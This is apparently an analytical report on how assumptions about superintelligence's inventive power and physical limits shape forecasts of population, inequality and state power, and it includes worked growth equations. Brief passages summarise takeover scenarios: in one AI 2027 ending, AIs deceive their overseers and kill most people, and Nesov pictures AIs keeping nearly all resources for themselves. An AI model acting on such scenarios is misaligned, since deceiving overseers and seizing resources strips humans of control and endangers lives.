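# Assumptions about what superintelligence could build, and how they shape long-range forecasts

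## What do the two assumptions claim, and who makes them?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many forecasts of the far future assume that such a system could soon build things well beyond present engineering, such as spacecraft that approach the speed of light, bodies that do not age, and solar collectors all around the Sun. These forecasts depend on two assumptions, one about what a superintelligence could work out and one about what physics and available resources allow anyone to make.

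Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems), pictures a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent technology much faster than people could and design their own more powerful successors. In a passage in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), she argues that a year or two after this population first exists, the AI civilisation will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which machines place atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

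Cotra (2026) expands on the picture behind the forecast in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep copying itself if every human died. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. To keep growing after that, the AI population would have to discover new science and new sources of power and raw materials. Eventually its code might run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She expects growth to stop only near hard physical limits. The post gives no dates for the inventions that would follow self-sufficiency.

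This report takes the arrival of superintelligence as given and leaves aside the dispute over whether and when anyone will build it. It covers conditional forecasts, which describe what happens if a stated assumption holds.

### Two assumptions, five claims

The potency assumption is that superintelligence could quickly solve most technical problems that have a solution. The achievability assumption is that the technologies in question are physically possible and that someone could build them with resources within reach.

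A definition of "superintelligence" can easily include the potency assumption. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes superintelligence as advanced, self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. That description is about thinking, but the same article reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is unclear what a thousandfold gain in capability would mean in metallurgy, for example. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra admits that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without listing the feats it should manage in the real world. But if the definition lists those feats, the potency assumption becomes true by definition and no evidence can bear on it. This report therefore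 defines superintelligence by cognitive work only and leaves open which real-world feats it could manage.

A Dyson swarm makes a good test case. It is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light, and it is a standard example of a megastructure, an artificial structure on the scale of a planet or larger. The sentence "superintelligence could build a Dyson swarm" usually bundles five claims:

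1. Physics allows a Dyson swarm.
2. Someone can discover how to make one.
3. The available matter and energy suffice to build it.
4. All this happens quickly.
5. Someone chooses to do it.

Any of these can be true while the next is false.

Physics seems to allow a swarm. Solar panels already work in orbit, and the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts. But a swarm would also need machinery that mines an airless planet and maintains itself for decades without human help. Even if physics permits such machinery, every search for a workable design could fail.

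Even if the search succeeds, the design might need more of some scarce element than the inner solar system holds in reachable form. It might also fail on energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a collector wears out before then, the swarm can't grow from its own output.

Suppose that collectors do return the energy used to make them, and that all their output goes into making more collectors. The swarm then doubles in size about once every payback time. A trillionfold expansion takes about forty doublings, which is forty years if the payback time is one year and four centuries if it is ten. Both expansions are equally possible, but only the faster one belongs in a forecast for this century. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that energy is the only constraint.

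Even if a Dyson swarm could be built in forty years, someone would still have to want it. The government or company that controls the machinery may have no use for so much power, or may have promised its rivals not to dismantle Mercury.

The two assumptions don't cover all five claims. Achievability covers physics and resources, and potency covers discovery and its speed. Neither covers the speed of construction or the choice to build. A superintelligence could finish the design in an afternoon, with every material within reach, and the building work could still take centuries. Construction would then be the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. A forecaster can therefore accept both assumptions in full and still not know when a Dyson swarm will be built, or whether one will be built at all.

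How much this matters depends on the technology. Cotra's sentence is about developing a spacecraft, and one working prototype would be enough to make it true, so construction time matters less than it does for a swarm. The claim about choice matters more for body modification (deep changes to the human body, from ending ageing to taking a chosen form or a non-biological body), because millions of people would each have to want the change.

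### From the intelligence explosion to technological maturity

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the potency assumption an early form in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*. The feedback loop concerns the design of machines, but the claim about the last invention goes further, because it holds only if the machine can also take over all other inventing, in fields such as medicine and materials.

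Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity because he thought old models would have to be discarded and new rules would govern human life. He took the word from a remark by John von Neumann about technology's accelerating pace. Vinge's view is hard to reconcile with forecasts like Cotra's, because if existing models stop working at the singularity, a model that predicts near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two later ought to be suspect too.

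Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, addresses this problem in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) by arguing that predictability need not fall with distance in time. Nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, yet it can be quite predictable that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, we might be able to predict fairly well where technology will end up without being able to predict how it will get there.

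In his Technological Completion Conjecture, Bostrom proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", civilisation will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this end point technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all physically possible capabilities.

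The condition limits the conjecture to civilisations that continue research, so one that goes extinct, collapses for good or permanently gives up research does not refute it. Bostrom also says that the conjecture could be false even if the condition is met. Some technology might be consistent with physical laws and material constraints but so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Or a capability might be reachable by only one technological route, which people could take but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. In terms of the five claims, the conjecture is an inference from physical possibility to discovery, and the inference would fail in either case.

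He expects it to hold because the effects of research priorities fade over time. A neglected capability may arrive by some indirect route, and if it doesn't, general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all.

Bostrom points to a method for judging which technologies could eventually be built. The engineer Eric Drexler named it "theoretical applied science", and it is also known as exploratory engineering. It means working out from known physics whether and how a technology that nobody can yet build could work. Bostrom thinks it is arguably the best method for such questions, though it won't settle every case.

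The conjecture sets no date, so a civilisation that took ten million years to reach technological maturity would still satisfy it. Superintelligence would add speed. In a remark that Vikas Shah reproduces, Bostrom says that with superintelligence the "whole panoply of physically possible technologies could be realized in short order", because inventing them would take much less time. He calls this "a telescoping of the future", in which developments that once seemed millennia away would arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence.

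*The future will be weirder than that* argues that another 500 years of human research would at minimum yield molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes, so superhuman AI working a hundred times faster could develop them in "five years or so". Holden Karnofsky argues for a similarly compressed timeline in *Most Important Century*, his series of essays on Cold Takes, but bases it on mind uploading. He writes that uploading could lead to unprecedented productivity and control of the environment, and perhaps to a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

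Telescoping requires stronger assumptions than the conjecture does. Bostrom's case for eventual completion relies on steady improvement in physical instruments, which someone has to build, calibrate and run. Dividing 500 years by 100 is valid only if that work speeds up a hundredfold along with the thinking. But a short interval also makes the conjecture's condition easier to meet, since there are fewer years in which a war or a collapse could end research.

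### Who holds which view today

Cotra suggests comparing positions by asking how much AI would speed up technological progress. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work that scientists and engineers now do in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress at the old human pace would these fields make in each calendar year? Answers vary widely, and Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Cotra, puts experts' disagreement about AI's impact at a factor of 1,000.

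**Nearly unlimited and fast.** In the view Cotra labels "fast takeoff", AI that fully automates AI research improves itself beyond recognition within months, while physical technology barely changes. It then takes only months, weeks or even days to create what human researchers would have needed centuries for. Cotra is describing a school of thought, and her own "year or two" is a little slower but still near this end of the range. She also told Wiblin that there is a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is 400 years of progress per calendar year. Bostrom's telescoping belongs here, as do *The future will be weirder than that* and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI self-improvement from the AI Futures Project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leans the same way, and includes drastically longer healthy lives among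 the possible gains and nanotechnology among the new dangers. These writers are all confident that AI would discover a great deal quickly, but they don't all agree about what people would choose to do with the results.

**Powerful, but slowed by the physical world.** *The industrial explosion* states this view clearly. An industrial explosion is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The essay predicts that it will start after the intelligence explosion, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones, and that it will run more slowly, partly because the underlying technology improves more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Multiplied together, these two trends give a doubling roughly every eight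 months. The essay's guess for robots is a doubling every one to four years, so AI improves faster even at the optimistic end of that range. However, much of the argument depends on the robot range, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also belongs in this middle group, because he lists factors that limit progress however intelligent the researcher is. Epoch AI fits loosely too. It finds very rapid gains in AI ability plausible but thinks hardly anyone has studied how hard the technologies themselves are to develop. Even a view labelled "slow" can be close to the fast view. In Cotra's "slow takeoff", the feedback loop has to wait for robots to automate the whole industry behind AI, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

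**Held back by complexity and institutions.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, are the best-known proponents of this view. They argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which they expect to take decades. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the same newsletter, predicts radically different jobs, a lot of adaptation, and a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI together. They fit this view imperfectly because they also doubt that AI will get far ahead of people who have good tools. Part of their disagreement with Cotra is therefore about the premise of superintelligence, and granting that premise removes this part but leaves their argument about adoption.

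Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, is sceptical about a narrower question, whether AI will become self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he says this might never happen, and he and Cotra discuss the limits of today's humanoid robots, profit incentives, and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but can't fully write down. Cotra responds to worries about slow adoption in *Self-sufficient AI*. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay AI companies by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated, keen on new technology, and able to take over its own suppliers where they lag. Her argument is reasonable for chip factories but does not carry over to hospitals, where regulation is heavy and patients have a say.

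## How do the assumptions change predictions about society?

Demographers and economists who forecast to 2100 rarely say much about technology. They project births, deaths, workers and savings, and they treat some facts as fixed because these have hardly changed in recorded history: people grow old and die, their bodies and minds vary within a familiar range, production needs human workers, and everyone lives on one planet. The potency and achievability assumptions remove these constraints and bring changes forward from some distant century into the period the forecast covers.

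### Predictions that depend on a missing constraint

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest that people could plausibly stop dying of ageing and localised accidents soon after superintelligence arrives. Owners could then keep their capital for a very long time instead of leaving it to heirs, which could make the ranking of rich and poor more stable. They also think people who expect very long lives may care more about the distant future, because they might be there to enjoy it.

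Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, imagines medicine that cures ageing and also lifts people far above today's normal abilities. He would raise the average person to the 99th percentile in endurance, memory, willpower, mood and several other traits at once. He thinks this would make people effectively superhuman, even though for nearly every trait, some people already reach that level. The combination is very rare today. If five such traits were independent, only one person in ten billion would reach the 99th percentile in all five, and the world has fewer than ten billion people. Real traits are correlated, so a few such people may exist. Forecasts of school results, productivity or crime start from the present spread of abilities, so they would need a new starting point if such medicine existed.

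The assumption that labour is scarce matters most for predictions about the distribution of income. Bostrom and colleagues note that wages have always been distributed more equally than income from capital. AI that replaces workers would shift income from wages to capital, so inequality would widen if nothing else changed. But they expect total output to grow so much that a small share of it could support everyone. In their example, 5% of GDP gives every person on Earth $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. The gap between owners of capital and everyone else could therefore grow enormously while the poorest people became comfortable.

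In this example, the cash alone comes to $328 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. If that is 5% of world output, output must be about $6,600 trillion a year, roughly sixty times today's level. Reaching that level would take about 140 years at 3% annual growth, but only six years if output doubled annually. A pension planner could ignore the example in the first case but would have to rethink everything in the second.

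Removing one constraint can also tighten another. Crawford calculates that if the United States had a hundred AIs for every human, each running on one Nvidia H100 chip, the chips would draw about 12 terawatts. That is about 105 petawatt-hours of electricity a year. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), a forecast by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, projects that the whole world will use 71 petawatt-hours in 2060. Crawford's figure is probably too high, since newer chips do more work per watt, but the comparison shows how little room an ordinary energy forecast leaves for an AI workforce on this scale.

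The last constraint is being confined to a single planet. Bostrom and colleagues describe automated spacecraft that copy themselves and could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. They estimate that these stars could support about 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe, and far more digital minds. Crawford also expects people to settle space, but mainly for exploration and adventure. He thinks that the Earth's limits on materials, energy and room are orders of magnitude away, and that mining asteroids won't be profitable in the foreseeable future. If he is right, removing this constraint would change little about society in 2100, though it would greatly increase the number of people who will ever live.

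### A worked example: ageing stops in 2040

Population forecasts are useful for measuring the effect of a single assumption, because demographers publish their numbers year by year. *World Population Prospects 2024*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. The department identifies the number of future births as one of the main sources of uncertainty. It expects mortality to change slowly, with life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054.

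Now suppose that ageing stops for everyone in 2040 and that births continue exactly as projected. The yearly figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which reprints the UN series, are enough for a rough calculation:

- In 2040 about 9.18 billion people are alive.
- Between 2040 and 2099 there are 7.45 billion births.
- In the same sixty years there are 6.41 billion deaths.

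Adding the births and subtracting the deaths gives 10.2 billion, which matches the UN's total for 2100. Without deaths, the total would be 16.6 billion. That is an upper bound, because people would still die in accidents, epidemics and wars. If one person in a thousand died each year, roughly the risk young adults face today, the total would be about 15.9 billion. So the end of ageing would add about 5.7 billion people.

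Disputes about fertility usually change population projections by less than ageing does. Over the past decade, the UN has lowered its projection for 2100 by about 700 million. According to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, which is 1.3 billion below the UN's peak. The widest gap is in a UN scenario with low birth rates, where the population falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie. That is 3.2 billion below the main projection, a little over half the difference that ageing makes.

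| World population in 2100 | Ageing continues | Ageing stops in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| UN main projection of births | 10.2 billion | about 15.9 billion |
| UN low-birth-rate scenario | 7.0 billion | roughly 12.5 billion |

The bottom right figure is an estimate. Most of the people who would die before 2100 are alive today, so the low-birth-rate scenario has nearly as many deaths to prevent as the main one. Even with very low fertility, a world without ageing would have more people in 2100 than the UN's main projection shows.

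Wood Mackenzie argues that every long-range model the energy industry relies on should include falling fertility in its core scenario. By that standard, the core scenario should also include a modest chance of ending ageing. A one-in-eight chance of ending ageing in 2040 would raise the expected population in 2100 by about 700 million, as much as the UN has cut from its 2100 projection in a decade of revisions.

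The assumptions change the population's growth and age structure as well as its size. In the UN's projection, the population is shrinking by about 13 million a year in 2100, but in this scenario it is still growing by more than 90 million a year. More than half of all people would be over sixty, because everyone who was alive in 2040 would be, but they would not be frail. Planners would learn very little from pension ages or the usual ratio of workers to retired people.

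The result depends heavily on when ageing stops. If it stops in 2070 instead of 2040, the total for 2100 is about 13.4 billion, which is 2.5 billion lower. The weakest assumption in the example is that births stay as projected. People who stay young might have more children over their lives, or might keep putting off having them. Births after 2040 would have to be nearly four-fifths lower than the UN projects to bring the total back to 10.2 billion. The example also assumes that everyone is cured at once, but people would have to want the treatment and be able to get it.

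UN DESA says that population is far more predictable than technology, at least in the short and medium term. This is true as long as technology doesn't change the death rate much. If a forecaster also gives substantial weight to the possibility that it will, the population forecast becomes about as uncertain as the technology forecast.

### If only one assumption holds

The two assumptions can fail separately, which gives four possible worlds. Superintelligence exists in all four and does cognitive work cheaply. If achievability is false, nobody can end ageing or build self-copying factories. If only potency is false, these technologies arrive late. The entries are judgements about what would probably follow. They assume that the technologies are either all possible or all impossible, but ageing might be curable and self-copying factories impossible, or the other way round.

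| | Inequality | Population | Balance of power between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potency true, achievability true** | Owners of AI and natural resources pull far ahead, perhaps permanently. A small share of output could make everyone comfortable. | About 16 billion by 2100 if ageing ends in 2040 and births hold up. Digital minds could add far more. | A lead of months may be decisive. |
| **Potency true, achievability false** | Owners of AI gain quickly, then growth slows. Land, energy and materials stay expensive. | Close to the UN's range, with some gains from better medicine. | The leader soon runs out of new weapons to invent, and rivals catch up. |
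| **Potency false, achievability true** | Office workers lose income first. Governments have decades to adjust taxes and benefits. | Close to the UN's range until ageing ends, perhaps next century. | Leads build up slowly, so industrial size, alliances and spying matter. |
| **Potency false, achievability false** | AI replaces much office work, but living standards rise by familiar amounts. | Fertility decides. | AI improves cyberattacks and planning, but nuclear deterrence probably survives. |

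Population leaves the UN's range this century only in the top row, which requires just one technology, a cure for ageing. A forecaster who expects that cure by 2040 should expect close to 16 billion people, even if they doubt nanotechnology and Dyson swarms.

Inequality rises in every row, at least at first, because cheap cognitive work lowers the value of educated labour. The assumptions matter more for the living standards of people who own nothing. If output grows sixtyfold, a government can give them a good income with a tax that the rich barely notice. If growth stops early, providing the same income takes a much larger share of output, and the politics look more like today's.

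The balance of power between states depends mostly on how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to fifty years of ordinary research. Bostrom and colleagues think that in some scenarios the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, could gain enough of an advantage to determine the whole future. They add that a regime with automated police and surveillance would no longer need the support of the public or of a wider elite, so it could keep more of the national output for itself.

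A technological lead can't last forever if there is a ceiling on technology. Vladimir Nesov makes this point about alien civilisations in a 2025 essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Two technologically mature civilisations have the same capabilities, so what matters at their border is who can claim the territory. The same reasoning applies to states on Earth. A state that reaches the ceiling first has an advantage only until its rivals reach it too, unless it uses that time to take resources or to stop them.

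### What four forecasts leave scarce

Well-known forecasts of the far future disagree sharply about how people would live. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what could become abundant.

In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom removes the most constraints. He assumes technological maturity and that humanity has solved its main political problems, so the book is closer to a thought experiment than to a forecast. Machines do all the paid work, and he asks what would happen to effort outside work. There is little reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to go shopping if an AI knows your taste better than you do. Machines might even be better at parts of bringing up a child. Purpose becomes scarce, and Bostrom looks for it in activities that only count if a person does them, such as playing a game, keeping a promise or continuing a tradition. His question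 is only pressing if both assumptions hold, because people would still have plenty to do in a world where ageing continues and energy is expensive.

*AI 2027* leaves politics unsolved and moves much faster. Superintelligence appears within a few years of the scenario's start, and the American and Chinese governments set up special zones where robots build factories and more robots. In one ending, the AIs deceive the people in charge, use the robot economy to become independent of them, and kill almost everyone with biological weapons around 2030. In the other, a small American group keeps control. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty, but owners of AI companies become vastly richer, and even they rank below the few people who control the AIs. In both endings, therefore, the scarce resource is control over the AIs. The scenario needs fast construction as well as fast discovery, because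 AIs that still depended on human workers for chips and electricity could not keep running without them.

The economist Robin Hanson deliberately leaves superintelligence out of *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that people learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds AI that can replace human workers. An emulation, or "em", behaves as the original person would, so Hanson can apply ordinary economics and psychology to it. Companies keep copying the few hundred most productive people as long as an em's wage exceeds the cost of running it, which drives wages down nearly to that cost. The economy doubles every month or so, while most ems earn just enough to exist and biological humans live off their investments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Hanson estimates that cheap human-level machine intelligence could plausibly raise world output by several orders of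 magnitude within a few years. Monthly doubling would be more than enough, since it would multiply output by about 4,000 in one year.

Hanson predicts explosive growth without the potency assumption, because he needs only one large invention that can be copied cheaply. He also shows that such growth doesn't guarantee comfort. Bostrom and colleagues arrive at $40,000 a year for everyone because they divide a huge output among a fixed number of humans. If the number of people or ems sharing the output grows as fast as the output, income per head doesn't rise. Whether anyone limits the copying of minds may matter more for living standards than whether technology reaches its ceiling.

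Nesov treats technology as almost effortless to obtain and expects the competition to be over matter and computing power. His essay predicts "permanent disempowerment", in which humanity survives and lives very well but controls only a tiny part of the reachable universe. He argues that mature AIs would have no practical use for people, and therefore no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping people alive and happy would take almost no technological effort and only a little matter. If training on human writing leaves AIs with even a slight concern for human welfare, they would set aside that much for people and keep everything else. A human who wanted to grow into a mind as powerful as theirs would then lack the resources.

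The argument needs that slight concern, and several people who commented on the essay doubted that it would be enough. One repeated Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison, in which the Earth's share of the Sun's light is like fifty cents out of a billion-dollar fortune, yet billionaires do not give fifty cents to everyone who would like it. Nesov replied that nobody has the resources to solve every problem of that kind, whereas humanity as a whole is one conspicuous thing that takes few resources to preserve. His reply is reasonable for AIs that are in no hurry, but weaker during the early industrial build-up, when the Earth's surface may be the most useful material within reach. Nesov accepts this, and suggests that AIs might store people as data, or even recreate humanity later from genetic records. In the second case, the people now living could die and his forecast of human survival would still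 be correct.

Nesov's "future of humanity" includes minds that descend from our civilisation but were never human. Hanson's billions of ems might count as population under Nesov's definition, but a UN projection would not include them. Forecasts of future population therefore disagree partly because they count different beings.

### Do changing motives make prediction impossible?

All these forecasts assume that some present-day motives will persist in a world that could change them. Hanson's ems want to work, and the parents in the UN's projection want about as many children as trends suggest. But if people could choose their own willpower and mood, as Crawford hopes, they could presumably also choose how ambitious to be, or whether to want a family. One could then object that nobody can predict such a society at all, because the technology changes the people whose behaviour the forecast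 describes.

The population example is easy to criticize because its births come from a projection in which parents expect to live to about eighty. If people with unlimited time kept postponing children, births might fall by the four-fifths needed to cancel the effect of ending ageing. No one has observed a population without ageing, so there is little evidence either way.

However, acting in the world on any motive takes matter and energy, and physics limits both. Nesov names the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe as the only long-run constraints. These constraints are enough to make some firm predictions. A population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would reach 10^35 people after about 5,800 years, which is as many as Bostrom and colleagues think all the reachable stars could support over the rest of the universe's lifetime. In that time,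 light would travel only 5,800 light-years, a small part of the way across our galaxy. So whatever people want, growth of 1% a year has to end within 6,000 years.

Competition narrows the possibilities further. Suppose 99.9% of those ten billion people lose interest in having children, and the other 0.1% keep doubling their numbers every thirty years. The minority grows from ten million to ten billion in three centuries. A forecaster who knew only that most people had lost interest in children would badly underestimate the long-run population. Likewise, companies, states or AIs that want more energy and territory than their neighbours do end up with most of it.

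This reply assumes that the minority passes on its wish to grow and that nobody stops it from growing. A single world authority could, and Nesov expects superintelligent government of some kind in any future where humanity survives. If one authority sets the rules, its motives matter a great deal, and forecasters can no longer predict them from competition.

Physical limits are also much more useful for forecasting the year 8000 than 2100. Sixteen billion people would be far below any physical limit, so population forecasts for this century still depend on guesses about how many children people will want. Rivalry between states is more useful for forecasting this century, because a government whose neighbour is building automated factories has a strong reason to build its own, even if its citizens would be happy with less.

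## How would greater intelligence speed up invention?

The case for the potency assumption starts with what a company could do once it has an AI system that does research as well as a good human scientist.

Running more copies of an AI can speed up invention by adding researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario that starts with a hundred thousand AI researchers at the level of human experts. If their number grew 25-fold a year, roughly the paper's estimate of the trend, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in about seventeen months.

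The company can also run each copy faster. At a hundred times human speed, an AI does a year's worth of human reading and reasoning in under four days. A hundred copies at human speed can't always match this, because many problems have steps that depend on earlier ones.

The effect of better ideas is harder to quantify. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They also mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. So a somewhat better mind can achieve more than many ordinary ones. We can only guess how far this extends beyond the human range. Productivity is usually measured by citations, which reflect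 fame as well as ability, and voting is a poor way to choose chess moves.

Copies can also share what they learn. Each person needs about twenty years of education before doing original research, but a company can train one AI in a new field and copy it onto every machine it owns. The same AI could be an expert in many fields and notice that a method from one solves a problem in another.

Each of these advantages increases the amount of thinking that goes into research. How much faster invention becomes depends on what else research needs.

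### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress within ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times as fast. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and nuclear fission is discovered about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb.

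MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on how fast AI research effort will grow, which they estimate at 25-fold a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. Together these make training more than ten times as effective each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use the whole gain to make AI researchers cheaper to run rather than smarter. Prices roughly fit this assumption. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short fragments of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by the tenfold gain gives the 25-fold estimate.

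The paper describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster than the number of human researchers, based on annual growth of 2,400% for AI and about 4% for humans. Dividing the percentages this way exaggerates the contrast. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years, a ratio of about 80, which supports the argument just as well.

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

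growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If β is above zero, progress gets harder as technology advances, because people make the easy discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out".

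The evidence for fishing out comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the paper's estimate that the world's effective number of researchers has risen about 20-fold since 1930, while technology has kept improving at roughly the same rate. They also take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from the paper. With these values, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year to keep technology improving by 1.25% a year.

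If the pace of technological progress scales with research effort to the power of 0.75, making it ten times faster takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort. Because new ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires research effort to reach roughly 600 times its starting level (21.5 × 29).

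The paper's conservative scenario starts when AI matches human researchers, and assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still get 2.5 times better and the computing power for running AI still doubles, so research effort grows fivefold. Over the decade, it grows ten-million-fold, which the paper calculates would produce more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, where AI does accelerate its own improvement, research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold.

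If effort grows smoothly, the equation gives lower estimates of progress. Achieving a century of progress in a decade then takes about 2,700 times more effort, and the conservative scenario yields about 280 years of progress. In this range, overestimating the final research effort by a factor of ten overstates progress by only about fifty years, so the conclusion would hold despite several such errors.

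The estimate is much more sensitive to the shape of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version without fishing out, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, as it might if extra researchers soon ran out of useful work to do in parallel. With their settings, a tenfold faster pace takes about 160,000 times more effort, and the conservative scenario yields only about 70 years of progress in its decade.

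The paper allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Its text gives the conservative scenario as ten-billion-fold growth, but its table gives ten-million-fold. With the table's figure, the safety margin is a factor of a thousand rather than a million. That is still a large margin, but the calculation assumes that more thought can always make up for missing equipment.

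### When one step can't go faster

Suppose that a share s of a project's duration goes on work that nobody can accelerate, and that the rest runs k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments, so the fraction of time spent waiting, s, is 0.2. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, the eight years shrink to about three days. The two years of waiting remain, so the whole project goes about 5 times faster. That is also the limit, even if the thinking were infinitely fast.

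Economists describe the same problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They sometimes call an input that holds back everything else a weak link. When the elasticity is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is one or above, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. The speed-up formula is the special case in which the elasticity is 0.5.

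The table uses the standard production function with constant elasticity, with weights of 0.2 for equipment and 0.8 for thought. It multiplies thought by 1,000 and keeps equipment the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold |
| 0.67 | 20-fold |
| 1 | 250-fold |

So the gain from superintelligence could be 5-fold or 250-fold depending on a number between 0.5 and 1, and nobody has a good estimate of it. It should be easiest to estimate in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well researchers and computing power for experiments replace each other in that field, but the results were inconclusive.

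One reply to the bottleneck argument is that a superintelligence could also redesign the slow steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if thought were abundant, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations. If all this made the slow fifth of the project ten times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 5 to 48. Making thought a million times faster instead of 1,000 times would barely change the overall speed-up, so a superintelligence would gain most by working on whatever is slowest.

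I find this reply convincing for work in which a clever design can replace many crude trials.

Greater intelligence would speed up invention less where the experiment consists of waiting. A trial to test whether a drug makes people live longer has to run until some participants die, however well designed it is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. They answer that a century of progress is an average across fields, so it could happen even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided other fields advanced enough. But using an average makes their conclusion less useful for predicting particular technologies. For example, a forecast about ageing depends on progress in medicine, which could advance by only twenty years' worth in a decade that brought a century of progress on average.

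### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and environments

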